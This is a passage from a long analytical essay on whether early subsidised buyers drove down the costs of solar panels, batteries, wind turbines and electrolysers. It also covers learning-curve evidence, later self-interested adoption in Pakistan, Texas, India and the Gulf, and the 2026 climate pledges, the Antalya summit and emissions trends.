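| Packs for electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| All packs, China | $88 | +2% |
| All packs, Europe | $130 | −4% |
| All packs, North America | $145 | +16% |

Some of the rise in storage prices reversed an unusually large fall in 2025, when stationary packs became 45% cheaper. At a 20% learning rate, learning alone would produce a fall that size only after 2.7 doublings of cumulative output, which would have had to grow more than sixfold in one year. McKerracher instead points to a glut in China, where factories made over twice as many storage cells in 2025 as the whole world installed. Prices rose again when Chinese demand for storage exceeded expectations in 2026, but stationary packs remained about a third cheaper than in 2024.

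The cheaper a battery is, the more its price depends on the price of its materials. Suppose a pack costs $1,000, of which $50 is for metals. If the metals double in price, the pack becomes 5% more expensive. Once better manufacturing has cut all the other costs from $950 to $50, the same increase makes the pack 50% more expensive. Manufacturers can respond by changing the battery's chemistry. In 2025 they absorbed higher metal prices partly by using more lithium iron phosphate, which needs no nickel or cobalt. These packs averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $128 for packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).

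Tariffs and taxes can also keep buyers from benefiting when production costs fall. In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, Kothari attributes the rise in North American battery prices to the Trump administration's tariffs and to more local production. Europe had better access to cheap Chinese batteries, and its prices fell. China introduced a consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries and reduced tax rebates for exporters.

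BloombergNEF had expected prices to fall in 2026, and it expects them to fall in 2027. Its longer forecasts have been too optimistic as well. Mercom India's *Lithium-ion Battery Prices Rise for First Time Since 2010 to $151/kWh* reported that in 2022 BloombergNEF expected packs to cost less than $100/kWh by 2026, having previously expected this by 2024. If the 2022 forecast was in 2022 dollars, it missed by less than it seems, because with inflation of 3% a year, $100 in 2022 would be about $113 in 2026.

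A single 5% rise is weak evidence against a trend that has cut prices by more than 90%. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery supply research, told Kothari that prices had peaked early in 2026 and were falling again. She expects smaller declines than in the past as the industry matures. This also follows from Wright's law, because each doubling of cumulative production takes more production than the last.

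### Technologies that learn unevenly

Cost forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, can depend heavily on whose experience is counted. An electrolyser's central component, the stack, comes in two main types. Alkaline stacks are an old technology made largely from cheap materials such as nickel, while proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks need platinum and iridium. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) ask what it would take to cut the cost of a PEM stack from $600 to $300 per kilowatt, assuming a learning rate of 20% by analogy with other mass-produced equipment.

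Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings. If PEM makers learn only from making PEM stacks, they start from about 1 gigawatt and reach the target at 9 gigawatts, after buyers have spent about $3 billion. If they also learn from alkaline stacks, they start from about 24 gigawatts. At the same learning rate, they then reach the target at roughly 200 gigawatts, after buyers have spent $60 billion, or 20 times as much. These figures count all spending on stacks, not only the excess over a rival's price.

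Separate learning makes the bill smaller, but nobody else's purchases help to lower costs. If Chinese and Western factories do not learn from each other either, each has to pay for its own doublings. Trade barriers and limits on sharing know-how can therefore raise the total cost of making a technology cheap worldwide.

Most of the cost of an electrolyser project is outside the stack, in supporting equipment, design and construction. Atouife and Jenkins estimate that if the United States learned only from its own projects, it would have to install about 54 gigawatts, and spend $64 billion on these items, to bring their cost down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning were global, the world would have to install 189 gigawatts, but other countries could install most of that. Hale's mechanism depends on global learning, because early action abroad cannot make a project cheaper if each country learns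 only from its own projects.

The evidence on installation is mixed. Installing rooftop solar panels still costs much more in the United States than in Germany or Australia. But Baumgärtner and Farmer found that when a country's balance-of-system costs differ from the world average, the gap tends to shrink over five to seven years. They think this may be because countries learn from one another. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive to build as the world has built more of them, although South Korea reduced its own costs.

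## Whether early buyers caused the fall in cost, and what they paid

Solar panels became cheaper as people bought more of them, but that alone does not show that the purchases lowered the cost. Lower prices also attract buyers, and engineers might have improved the panels anyway. Hale's account depends on early purchases having caused at least some of the fall in cost. If they did not, California, Denmark and Germany paid high prices for technology that would have become just as cheap without them.

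### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus, who proposed climate clubs, also raised the main statistical objection to learning curves. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), he argued that researchers cannot use the curve alone to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway.

Two equations show why. Let h be the yearly rate at which cost would fall whatever anyone produced, α the exponent in Wright's law and g the yearly growth in output, with all rates measured as changes in logarithms. When output grows steadily, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so

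yearly fall in cost = h + αg

Suppose also that each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%, and that sales grow by z a year for other reasons, such as rising incomes. Then

g = ε × (yearly fall in cost) + z

A researcher who compares cost with cumulative output in effect divides the yearly fall in cost by g, which gives

measured α = (h + αz) / (εh + z)

If producers learn nothing from experience, the true α is zero, but the measured α is h / (εh + z), which is still above zero.

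Suppose that solar modules became 11% cheaper a year for reasons unconnected with production, that each 1% fall in price raised sales by 2%, and that demand also grew by 8.5% a year on its own. Output would then grow by 37% a year, and the measured learning rate would be about 23%. Both figures match the real ones for solar modules, even though production does nothing to lower costs in this example. The newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* points out that governments in such a world could not make renewable energy cheaper by scaling up production.

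Researchers can include the passage of time as a second possible cause of falling costs, but they can rarely separate the two causes when output grows steadily. If output grows by 37% a year, a learning rate of 23% with no independent progress would produce the same cost history as a learning rate of 13% with independent progress of 5% a year. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) report in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that some of Nordhaus's estimates changed more than tenfold when he added a time trend.

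It is also hard to tell what made batteries cheaper. Ziegler and Trancik found that cell prices fell by 13% a year, or by 20% with each doubling of the market, or by 40% with each doubling of patent filings. All three figures describe the same fall in price, so a reader could attribute all of it to time, to sales or to research.

### Taking the cost of a solar panel apart

One way around the problem is to set the curve aside and examine how the product itself changed. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, did this for silicon modules, whose typical cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They wrote the cost roughly as

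cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × share of production that works)

The calculation assumes that factory costs per module (labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment) fall by about 17% each time a factory doubles in size.

Because many things improved at once, the method has to divide the credit among them. Suppose the cost of the silicon in a module falls from $16 to $2 because the module needs half as much and each kilogram costs a quarter as much. Using less silicon would have saved $8 by itself, and the lower price would have saved $12. Those add up to $20, but the actual saving is $14. Kavlak and colleagues divide the saving in proportion to the logarithms of the changes. The price halved twice and the quantity halved once, so the lower price gets two-thirds of the credit.

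| Change between 1980 and 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Modules converted 15.2% of sunlight into electricity instead of 8% | 23% |
| Materials other than silicon became cheaper | 21% |
| Silicon fell from $126 to $26 per kilogram | 16% |
| Makers cut thinner wafers and wasted less silicon | 14% |
| Wafers grew from 90 to 243 square centimetres | 11% |
| A typical factory's yearly output grew from 1 to 1,000 megawatts | 11% |
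| The share of production that worked rose from 75% to 95% | 7% |
| Factory costs changed for reasons other than size | −4% |

They then assigned each improvement to a broader cause. Better efficiency counted as research, for example, and the rise in usable output as learning by doing, meaning the small gains that come from repeating a routine. By this count, public and private research accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon before 2001, when solar companies depended on the computer-chip industry for it.

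So learning by doing explains only a small part of solar's learning curve. Subsidies for buyers may still have caused much of the fall in cost, since larger sales also pay for private research and bigger factories. Kavlak and colleagues could not separate private from public research, so they assumed that each produced half of the gains from research. Adding half of the 59% from research to the 22% from bigger factories and the 7% from learning by doing gives their estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall. If private research achieved nothing, the figure would be roughly a third.

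The 60% estimate of policy's share is probably too high, because it counts all private research and all factory growth as results of policy. Some early buyers needed no subsidy, since panels were already the cheapest way to power a telephone relay far from the grid. The results also depend on how researchers categorise the costs. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Gregory Nemet's earlier breakdown, which treated every cost as dependent on factory size, attributed 46% to them.

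The overall percentages are shares of the fall in dollars, so they mostly describe the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall occurred. Germany introduced its main feed-in tariff for solar power only in 2000. The later fall, from $4.08 to $1.08, was still 74%, and larger factories accounted for 36% of it. Few companies would build a 1,000-megawatt-a-year factory without expecting many buyers, so the case that demand lowered costs is stronger for this period than for the earlier one.

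Other industries also contributed to the fall in solar costs, though Kavlak and colleagues estimate that at most 23% of it came from outside the solar industry. Solar companies adopted techniques such as slicing silicon with wire saws, and until the mid-2000s they mostly used silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected. When solar demand outgrew this supply, silicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008, until producers built more capacity. A subsidised boom can therefore raise costs for a few years before it lowers them.

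*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applies the same method to the fall in the cost of cylindrical battery cells between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. It attributes 38% of the fall to packing more charge into each cell, 18% to cheaper material for the cathode (the positive electrode) and 14% to reductions in costs other than materials. Research, mostly in chemistry and materials science, produced more than half of the fall. Economies of scale were the second-largest cause, according to MIT News.

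For much of that period, the main buyers of lithium-ion cells were makers of camcorders, phones and laptops, who valued light batteries enough to pay a high price. Carmakers and power companies benefited later. The history supports Hale's idea that one group's purchases can lower costs for another, but these first movers were not trying to limit climate change.

### A test from wartime production

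Nordhaus's problem would largely disappear if production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in the Second World War. The American armed forces ordered equipment because they needed it, whether or not it was getting cheaper, and orders grew very quickly before levelling off and declining. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached about 400 a month that September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output shrank, which suggests that total experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

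Lafond and colleagues used three datasets. The first two columns of figures in the table give the learning rates implied by their estimates, before and after allowing for steady improvement over time.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle (152 monthly series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
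| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Prices in War Department contracts | 12% | 7% | 54% |

An ordinary learning curve overstated the effect of experience in all three data sets, by a little for labour and by about three-quarters for unit costs and contract prices. The researchers concluded that experience and time had contributed roughly equally. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience is not statistically significant once time is included, and it disappears if the model gives each branch of the War Department its own trend.

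The wartime results apply only loosely to clean energy. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas solar panels have gone through many redesigns. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research on each product, so research that grew at the same time may explain some of the effect they credit to experience. The effect also varied greatly between products, and they warn that subsidising demand is likely to work only for products whose costs have fallen with experience in the past.

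Whether orders lower costs may also depend on how busy the factories already are. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* found that government orders raised productivity in wartime aircraft plants, mostly in those already short of capacity. Managers have less reason to find a better method when they can fill an order by using idle machines.

Early buyers would have made a large difference even if they caused only half of the fall in cost. Solar modules became 27 times cheaper between 1980 and 2012. If experience and time contributed equally to that proportional fall, time alone would have made modules about five times cheaper, and they would have cost $5.60 per watt in 2012 instead of $1.08. At that pace, they would have reached $1.08 only in 2044. Early buyers would therefore have brought cheap solar power forward by some three decades. Governments would still have had a reason to wait, since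 they would have got the other half of the fall without paying for it.

### Subsidies and solar innovation

Solar sales followed subsidies closely in the early 2010s. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) shows that German sales fell after the middle of 2012, when the government was lowering its feed-in tariff, although panels were still getting cheaper. Japanese sales rose after the government introduced a tariff following the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and fell when it reduced the tariff in 2015, again while prices were declining. If people had bought more panels only because they were cheaper, we would expect sales to have kept rising in both countries.

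Gerarden then modelled how these sales affected manufacturers. A company can invest in making its panels more efficient, which reduces the material needed per watt, and the investment is more worthwhile if the company expects to sell many panels. He estimated the model with 2010 to 2015 data on 15 companies that made about 70% of conventional panels, then calculated what would have happened without subsidies.

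If companies had made the same technical improvements anyway, 51% less solar capacity would have been installed. When Gerarden allowed companies to innovate less in response to lower sales, the reduction was 78%.

He also estimated that the innovation German subsidies encouraged increased solar installation in every market, with 86% of the additional capacity outside Germany. This comes close to measuring Hale's mechanism directly. It also supports Barrett's case, because a government that counts only domestic benefits would ignore most of what such a subsidy achieves.

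Both estimates depend on the model's account of how companies compete. Higher efficiency explains only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs over those years. Cheaper silicon and Chinese subsidies to manufacturers also lowered prices, and European consumer subsidies may have had less influence on those two factors.

A small subsidy programme can have much weaker effects. Bradt studied companies that install solar panels in California, and found that a 1% increase in a company's cumulative output cut its installation-specific costs by 0.7%. Competitors also learned from that company's experience, which gives each company less reason to pay for its own expansion. Yet a state subsidy increased solar adoption by only 4%. Gerarden found much larger effects, but for removing every subsidy in the world at once.

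Together, these studies suggest that demand caused part of the fall in cost, but not all of it. For solar modules, a reasonable estimate is that subsidised demand caused between a third and 60% of the fall, with a larger share after 2001 than before. Research was the largest direct cause for both solar modules and batteries, but some of it depended on demand, because companies fund research out of the sales they expect. Public research is also costly early action by governments, so it fits Hale's broader argument even though it does not involve buying the technology.

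### Who went first, and why

California led the world in installing wind turbines in the 1980s, but Hale notes that Danish companies supplied them. Those companies then got their own government interested in wind power, and Denmark introduced generous incentives. Germany began expanding its wind power in the 1990s and overtook California in 1996. Its feed-in tariff created a market large enough to attract Chinese manufacturers, and China and Texas were soon installing more wind power than the early adopters.

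The table shows wind spending per person, calculated by dividing Hale's figures for 1970 to 2000 by each place's approximate population in 2000. Hale's figures come from a 2001 study by Janet Sawin.

| First mover | Spending on wind | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $1.9 billion | $23 |
| California | $986 million | $29 |
| Denmark | $709 million | $130 |

Even in Denmark, this was only about $4 per person a year. Learning from production can hardly explain the whole 85% fall in the cost of wind power over those three decades, because at the 5% learning rate measured for turbine prices, cumulative output would have had to double 37 times. Turbines also became taller and more reliable, so each one produced more electricity for its price.

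Climate change was not the main reason for most of this early spending. Denmark depended on imported oil for about 90% of its energy when the oil crisis began in 1973. Californian wind farms grew out of the same worries about energy supply, and tax credits attracted private investors. Japan, which has little oil or gas of its own, began a national solar research programme in 1974 and subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. Its companies were making nearly half of the world's solar cells by 2005.

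Climate was more plausibly a motive in Germany. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that introduced the feed-in tariff in 2000 wanted to reduce emissions, though it also wanted to phase out nuclear power and build a new industry. Owners of solar panels received the tariff for 20 years, and other electricity customers paid for it through their bills.

Germany had about 33 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2012. If each kilowatt of capacity produces 900 kilowatt-hours a year and earns 15 to 25 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the electricity is worth, the extra cost is between €4.5 billion and €7.4 billion a year. Over 20 years, the commitment comes to roughly €90 billion to €150 billion, dozens of times what Germany had spent on wind by 2000. For comparison, Gerarden reports that the United States government spent $5.3 billion on solar subsidies in the 2013 fiscal year.

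Germany probably paid most of this money too late to lower costs much. It installed about two-thirds of the 33 gigawatts from 2010 to 2012, when the world was already producing panels in large numbers. Under Wright's law, at solar's learning rate, one extra gigawatt lowers the cost by about 7% if the world has made only 5 gigawatts, but by 0.4% if it has made 100. If Germany had cut its tariffs faster as panels became cheaper, it could have achieved much of the same effect on panel prices for a fraction of the cost.

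Chinese governments subsidised solar manufacturers well before China became a large market for panels, mainly to build an export industry. The manufacturers also benefited from expertise developed earlier in other countries. The founder of Suntech, one of the first large Chinese solar companies, had trained at an Australian university, and German engineering firms sold production equipment to Chinese factories. Companies in China produced about two-thirds of the world's panels between 2010 and 2015.

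These motives fit Hale's model well, because he expects first movers to act for private benefits such as energy security and new industries. They also limit what one can infer from the history, since governments that paid for wind turbines to replace imported oil may be unwilling to pay for measures whose benefits go almost entirely to other countries.

### Which countries kept the industries

Denmark benefited most from its early start. Vestas went bankrupt in 1986, after American tax credits expired and the Californian boom ended, but it recovered and is still one of the world's largest turbine makers. California had less success, and Kenetech, then the largest American turbine manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1996.

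The early solar manufacturers mostly lost to Chinese competition. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest solar cell maker, filed for insolvency in 2012, and SolarWorld followed in 2017. Japanese companies lost most of their market share. Suntech, a Chinese pioneer, also defaulted on its debts in 2013 after the industry had built too many factories. Local makers of wind turbines have some protection because turbines are heavy and expensive to ship, whereas a solar panel maker can supply the whole world from one place.

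Buyers elsewhere benefit from cheap panels whichever country makes them, but cheap panels may have held back innovation. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that China's subsidised expansion drove down prices while undermining promising alternatives to the standard silicon panel. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025), which is preliminary, also uses companies' patents to identify a negative effect of increased Chinese competition on innovation. If the alternatives would eventually have been cheaper than silicon, the expansion has made panels cheaper now but will make them more expensive later than they would otherwise have been.

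Losing the industry also weakens the incentive to go first with the next technology. A government that hopes to build an export industry by subsidising early buyers will be more reluctant to do so if it expects foreign factories to take the market. It may reserve the subsidies for domestic manufacturers or impose tariffs on imports, but both measures make the technology more expensive at home.

The United States put tariffs on imported solar panels. *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) finds that manufacturers responded by moving production to countries the tariffs did not cover, and that panel prices in the United States rose relative to those elsewhere. Domestic manufacturers gained modestly and the government collected some revenue, but consumers and the environment lost more. The tariffs also reduced employment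 and wages in the American solar industry as a whole, probably because higher prices left less work for panel installers.

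## Whether cheap technology has made later participation self-interested

Early buyers matter in Hale's model because they make a technology worth using later for countries that paid nothing towards its development. "Participation" can mean installing clean technology, making stronger pledges under the Paris Agreement, or emitting less, and a country can do one of these without the others. Suppose a country's demand for electricity grows by 10 units in a year, and it meets 7 of them with new solar farms and 3 by burning more coal. Its emissions have risen despite the new solar farms. It may still have kept its pledge, if it promised only to emit less than it would have without them.

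In 2025 and 2026, many late adopters installed solar panels, wind turbines and batteries for their own benefit. But the latest climate pledges were only slightly stronger than earlier ones, and global emissions did not begin a lasting decline.

### Fergus Green's argument

Three years before Hale's working paper, Fergus Green (2015), in *Nationally self-interested climate change mitigation*, argued that most mitigation is in a country's own interest even ignoring its effect on the climate. (He is not the Green who wrote *Existential Politics*.) He counts an action as self-interested if it increases the value of the economic resources that a country can use to produce welfare, with future gains discounted relative to the same gains today. Benefits without a market price, such as cleaner air, count too. Green chose this test because scholars who call climate a prisoner's dilemma also use it,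 so both sides would mean the same thing by self-interest.

Some measures pass the test by themselves, while others pass only if the same country or other countries take further steps. Green calls the second kind "contingently net-beneficial" and would discount their benefits for "contingency risk", which depends on how many actions and countries the benefit requires and how long it takes to arrive.

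For example, suppose that subsidizing a new technology costs a country 10 and brings it 16 if enough other countries adopt the technology too. The subsidy is worthwhile only if the chance of enough others adopting it is above 62.5%. If the 16 arrives five years later and the country discounts at 5% a year, it is worth about 12.5 today, and the chance has to be above about 80%. A country that buys the technology after others have made it cheap does not face this risk. This is close to Hale's argument, put in cost-benefit terms.

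Green concluded that there is a strong prima facie case that countries can make most of the cuts needed to decarbonise the world economy in ways that benefit them. He wanted to shift the burden of proof to those who say mitigation is a net cost. If he is right, countries are passing up many measures that would benefit them. He attributed this mainly to domestic interests, institutions and ideas that formed in the age of fossil fuels.

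A weakness of Green's definition is that an action only has to increase a country's resources, not maximize them. If a solar farm would gain a country 2 and a coal plant would gain it 3, the solar farm passes Green's test, but a self-interested government builds the coal plant. If the coal plant also does 5 worth of damage abroad, the world still has a collective action problem. Green acknowledged the difference between increasing resources and maximizing them, but thought it would seldom matter much in practice, except in places such as the poorest countries, where money for any investment is scarce. A stricter test is whether clean technology gains a country more than the best available alternative.

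### Who installs clean technology, and why

Motives are hard to observe, so the most useful cases are places where no climate policy required people to adopt clean technology, or where officials tried to slow its adoption.

Pakistan comes closest to a pure case of self-interested adoption. Grid electricity became much more expensive there after 2021, as the rupee fell and the government cut subsidies under agreements with the International Monetary Fund. Meanwhile, overproduction in China was making solar panels cheaper than ever. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of its grid's generating capacity. Households, farmers and factory owners bought most of them to reduce their own bills. Some could also sell surplus power to the grid at a generous price, but systems with such contracts totaled only about 4 gigawatts by the end of that year. In 2025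 the government, worried about the boom, put a 10% sales tax on imported panels and moved to cut the price paid for surplus power.

A grid has large fixed costs, which are spread over the electricity sold. If these costs come to 100 and customers buy 10 units, each unit has to cover 10. If customers who can afford solar panels then buy 3 fewer units, each remaining unit has to cover 14.3, which gives more people a reason to leave the grid. This is a form of increasing returns that Hale did not discuss. It speeds up adoption, but it also raises electricity prices for people too poor to buy panels.

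Texas needed more help from government. A 1999 state law required electricity retailers to buy some renewable power, customers paid about $7 billion for transmission lines to the windy west of the state, and federal taxpayers subsidised the wind and solar farms. Wind and solar supplied more than a third of the electricity on the main Texas grid in the first nine months of 2025. Few of the state's leaders wanted wind and solar power for the sake of the climate. The state senate passed several bills in 2025 to restrict wind and solar farms, but they failed in the lower house. By then many landowners were earning rent from turbines and panels.

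Texas does not yet show that wind and solar can grow without subsidies. Congress decided in 2025 to end the federal tax credits, and projects begun after 4 July 2026 qualify only if they are running by the end of 2027. If developers keep building at a similar pace without the credits, the case for self-interest will be much stronger.

India wants more electricity and fewer fuel imports. In 2025, non-fossil sources reached half of its generating capacity, five years earlier than it had pledged under the Paris Agreement. But capacity overstates their contribution, and coal still generates roughly three-quarters of India's electricity. A gigawatt of solar panels running at an average of 20% of its maximum output produces less than a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of coal plants running at 70%.

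The Gulf states have a motive that oil importers lack, because they can export the oil they stop burning at home. Saudi Arabia burns oil to generate electricity and plans to replace about a million barrels a day of oil and other liquid fuels with gas and renewables by 2030. If each barrel sells for $70, exporting that much oil would bring in about $26 billion a year. In Abu Dhabi, developers are combining 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night. The batteries could deliver that for 19 hours without sun. The project is a sign that storage has become cheap enough for at least one rich, sunny state to rely on it.

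China produces more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installed around 300 gigawatts of them in 2025. The Global Carbon Project estimates that China accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable power and electric vehicles. Chinese leaders have strong domestic reasons to support clean technology, since China is the world's largest importer of oil and its factories need customers.

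The Chinese glut complicates the argument. If manufacturers are selling at a loss, some of the saving to a buyer in Lahore comes from Chinese lenders and taxpayers instead of from learning, and it may not last. But higher module prices would have a limited effect on the cost of a large solar farm. In the earlier example of a farm costing $1,000 per kilowatt, including $300 for modules, a 20% rise in module prices would add only 6% to the total.

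Later adopters thus buy clean technology mostly for reasons of cost, security or industrial policy. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) reports that Simon Stiell, the head of the UN's climate secretariat, said solar power had grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago. Most countries have not needed payments or penalties to install it in large amounts, contrary to what some might have assumed in 2015. But a country that installs solar panels has not necessarily decided to use less coal.

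### Pledges

Hale expected governments to promise more at each five-year review as costs fell. The newest round of pledges tests this, because governments wrote them after solar panels and batteries had become far cheaper than they were during the Paris summit.

Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement are called nationally determined contributions (NDCs). By 27 March 2026, more than 130 countries had submitted new ones, mostly for 2035, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). The table shows what each round of pledges implied for carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

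| Round of pledges | Implied yearly change in energy emissions |
|---|---|
| First round, 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised pledges made around the Glasgow summit, 2021 | about −1%, until 2030 |
| New round | +0.4%, from 2024 to 2035 |
| New round, if countries also meet conditional targets | −0.3%, from 2024 to 2035 |

A government will meet a conditional target only if it receives something, usually finance. If governments met only their unconditional targets, energy emissions in 2035 would be about 4% higher than in 2024. By this measure, the new round of targets is weaker than the previous one.

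Much of the difference comes from the United States. President Trump began to withdraw the country from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, so the IEA no longer counts the American pledge. To keep its Glasgow pledge, the United States would have had to cut its emissions by roughly 5.5% a year. It produces 13% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so removing that pledge alone raises the global rate by about 0.7 percentage points, half of the gap between −1% and +0.4%. The other half means that the remaining countries did not raise their ambition enough to replace any of what the United States had promised.

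The averages also cover large differences between groups of countries. Under the new pledges, advanced economies would cut energy emissions by 5.5% a year, nearly halving them by 2035. Emissions in emerging economies would stay about level if conditional targets are met, and those in poorer developing economies would rise by 2.6% a year, compared with 3.1% in the past. Countries responsible for about 85% of emissions in North Africa and 45% in the Middle East had no adequate new pledge.

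The UN Emissions Gap Report, which covers all greenhouse gases, gives a more favourable figure: emissions would fall by up to 15% by 2035 if governments carried out their pledges in full. But even keeping warming below 2°C would require a 24% cut, according to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that pledges submitted after the previous year's report barely changed projected warming. The gap between governments' pledges and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow, but Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that this was largely because the UN researchers dropped the American pledge from the calculation.

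Weak pledges may also understate what countries will do. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends. China, a likely example, plans to reach 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2035, up from about 1,400 at the end of 2024. That requires adding about 200 gigawatts a year, but China added more than 350 in 2024. A government that fears embarrassment has a reason to promise less than it expects to do, just as participants in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment promised little when they had to pay for exceeding their pledges.

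This makes pledges a poor measure of progress in either direction. It is also a problem for Hale, who expected pledges to help drive action. If governments set targets that cheap technology would let them meet anyway, the pledges reflect progress without adding much to it.

The American withdrawal at least did not stop the process. Most governments missed the original deadline of February 2025, but well over half of the parties submitted new pledges after the United States announced that it would leave. This matches Hale's prediction, but a government loses little by submitting an easy target.

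### The Antalya summit

The Antalya summit in November 2026 showed that governments find it easier to agree on what to build than on what to close. Its overall decision failed after a dispute over fossil fuels, with objections from more ambitious countries as well as producers. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance for poorer countries.

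Around 80 countries, however, joined a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use from 23% to 35% by 2035. Final energy is the energy that users receive, such as petrol in a car or electricity in a home. Germany, Japan, Canada and South Korea were among the supporters, according to Daily Sabah's *Can COP31 host Türkiye's 'age of electricity' proposal slow global warming?*

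Supporters gave self-interested reasons. According to MeteoWeb's *COP31, la Turchia lancia l'impegno per il 35% di elettrificazione dei consumi* (2026), the summit's president, Murat Kurum, said the year's energy crisis had exposed how vulnerable countries are when they depend on imported energy. War with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas normally passes. Solar panels bought before such a crisis keep generating power during it, while a country's stored fuel lasts only a few months.

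The pledge does not require the additional electricity to come from clean sources. The tracking group Climate TRACE estimated that it would still cut emissions by about 4.1 billion tonnes a year, and by roughly twice as much if countries gave priority to clean power. An electric car can emit less than a petrol car even when it runs on coal power, because it turns about 80% of its energy into movement, compared with about 20% for a petrol car, according to Daily Sabah. To produce 10 units of movement, a petrol car needs 50 units of fuel. An electric car needs 12.5 units of electricity, which a coal plant with an efficiency of 40% generates by burning about 31 units of coal. Coal emits about a third more carbon dioxide than petrol for the same heat, so the electric car's emissions are about 15% lower. Losses on power lines and the emissions from making the battery could cancel most of this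 advantage, but it is much larger with gas or solar power.

The pledge may not change much. It sets a global target but no penalty for any country. Some developing countries opposed it because of the cost of new infrastructure. The United Nations had already reported that Turkey, the host, had the second-largest increase in emissions in 2025, after the United States. Still, the contrast between the pledge and the failed text fits both Hale's account and the domestic one. Electrification offers private benefits to most countries that import fossil fuels, while a promise to phase out those fuels makes clear which industry will lose.

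### Has clean energy replaced fossil fuels?

Fossil emissions seem likely to fall slightly in 2026, for the first time since the pandemic in 2020. The Global Carbon Project projects 38.2 billion tonnes, 0.4% less than in 2025, though its range runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise.

| | Projected change in fossil emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | −0.9% |
| United States | −1.3% |
| European Union | −1.5% |
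| India | +4.4% |
| World, oil | −1.9% |
| World, natural gas | −0.3% |
| World, coal | +0.6% |

Solar and wind power compete mainly with coal and gas, yet emissions from coal are rising. Most of the projected fall in 2026 emissions comes from oil, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes it largely to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Emissions also dipped in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026), and rose again each time. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects another rise once the oil tensions end, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

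Clean technology has nevertheless done much to limit emissions. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more emissions in 2026 than in 2025. That offsets around two-thirds of the growth in emissions from rising energy demand, so demand alone would have added about 0.75 billion tonnes, and clean technology reduces this to about 0.25 billion. Emissions are instead projected to fall by about 0.15 billion tonnes, so the oil shock and other causes account for the remaining difference of about 0.4 billion. The calculation is rough, because the shock also reduced demand, but it suggests that emissions would have risen in a calmer year.

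Clean energy has mostly been meeting new demand. It substitutes for fossil fuel that people would otherwise have burned, as Ritchie and Rosado (2026) note in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, but it has come on top of the fossil fuel they already burn.

The effect on emissions also depends on how people use the cheaper energy. If a region gets 70 units of electricity from new panels, and 20 of them go to uses that nobody would have paid for at the old price, the panels replace only 50 units of fossil power. A Pakistani farmer with a solar pump may stop buying diesel but also pump more water than before. People in poor countries benefit from the extra energy, but analysts who assume that every clean unit replaces a fossil one will overstate the emissions avoided.

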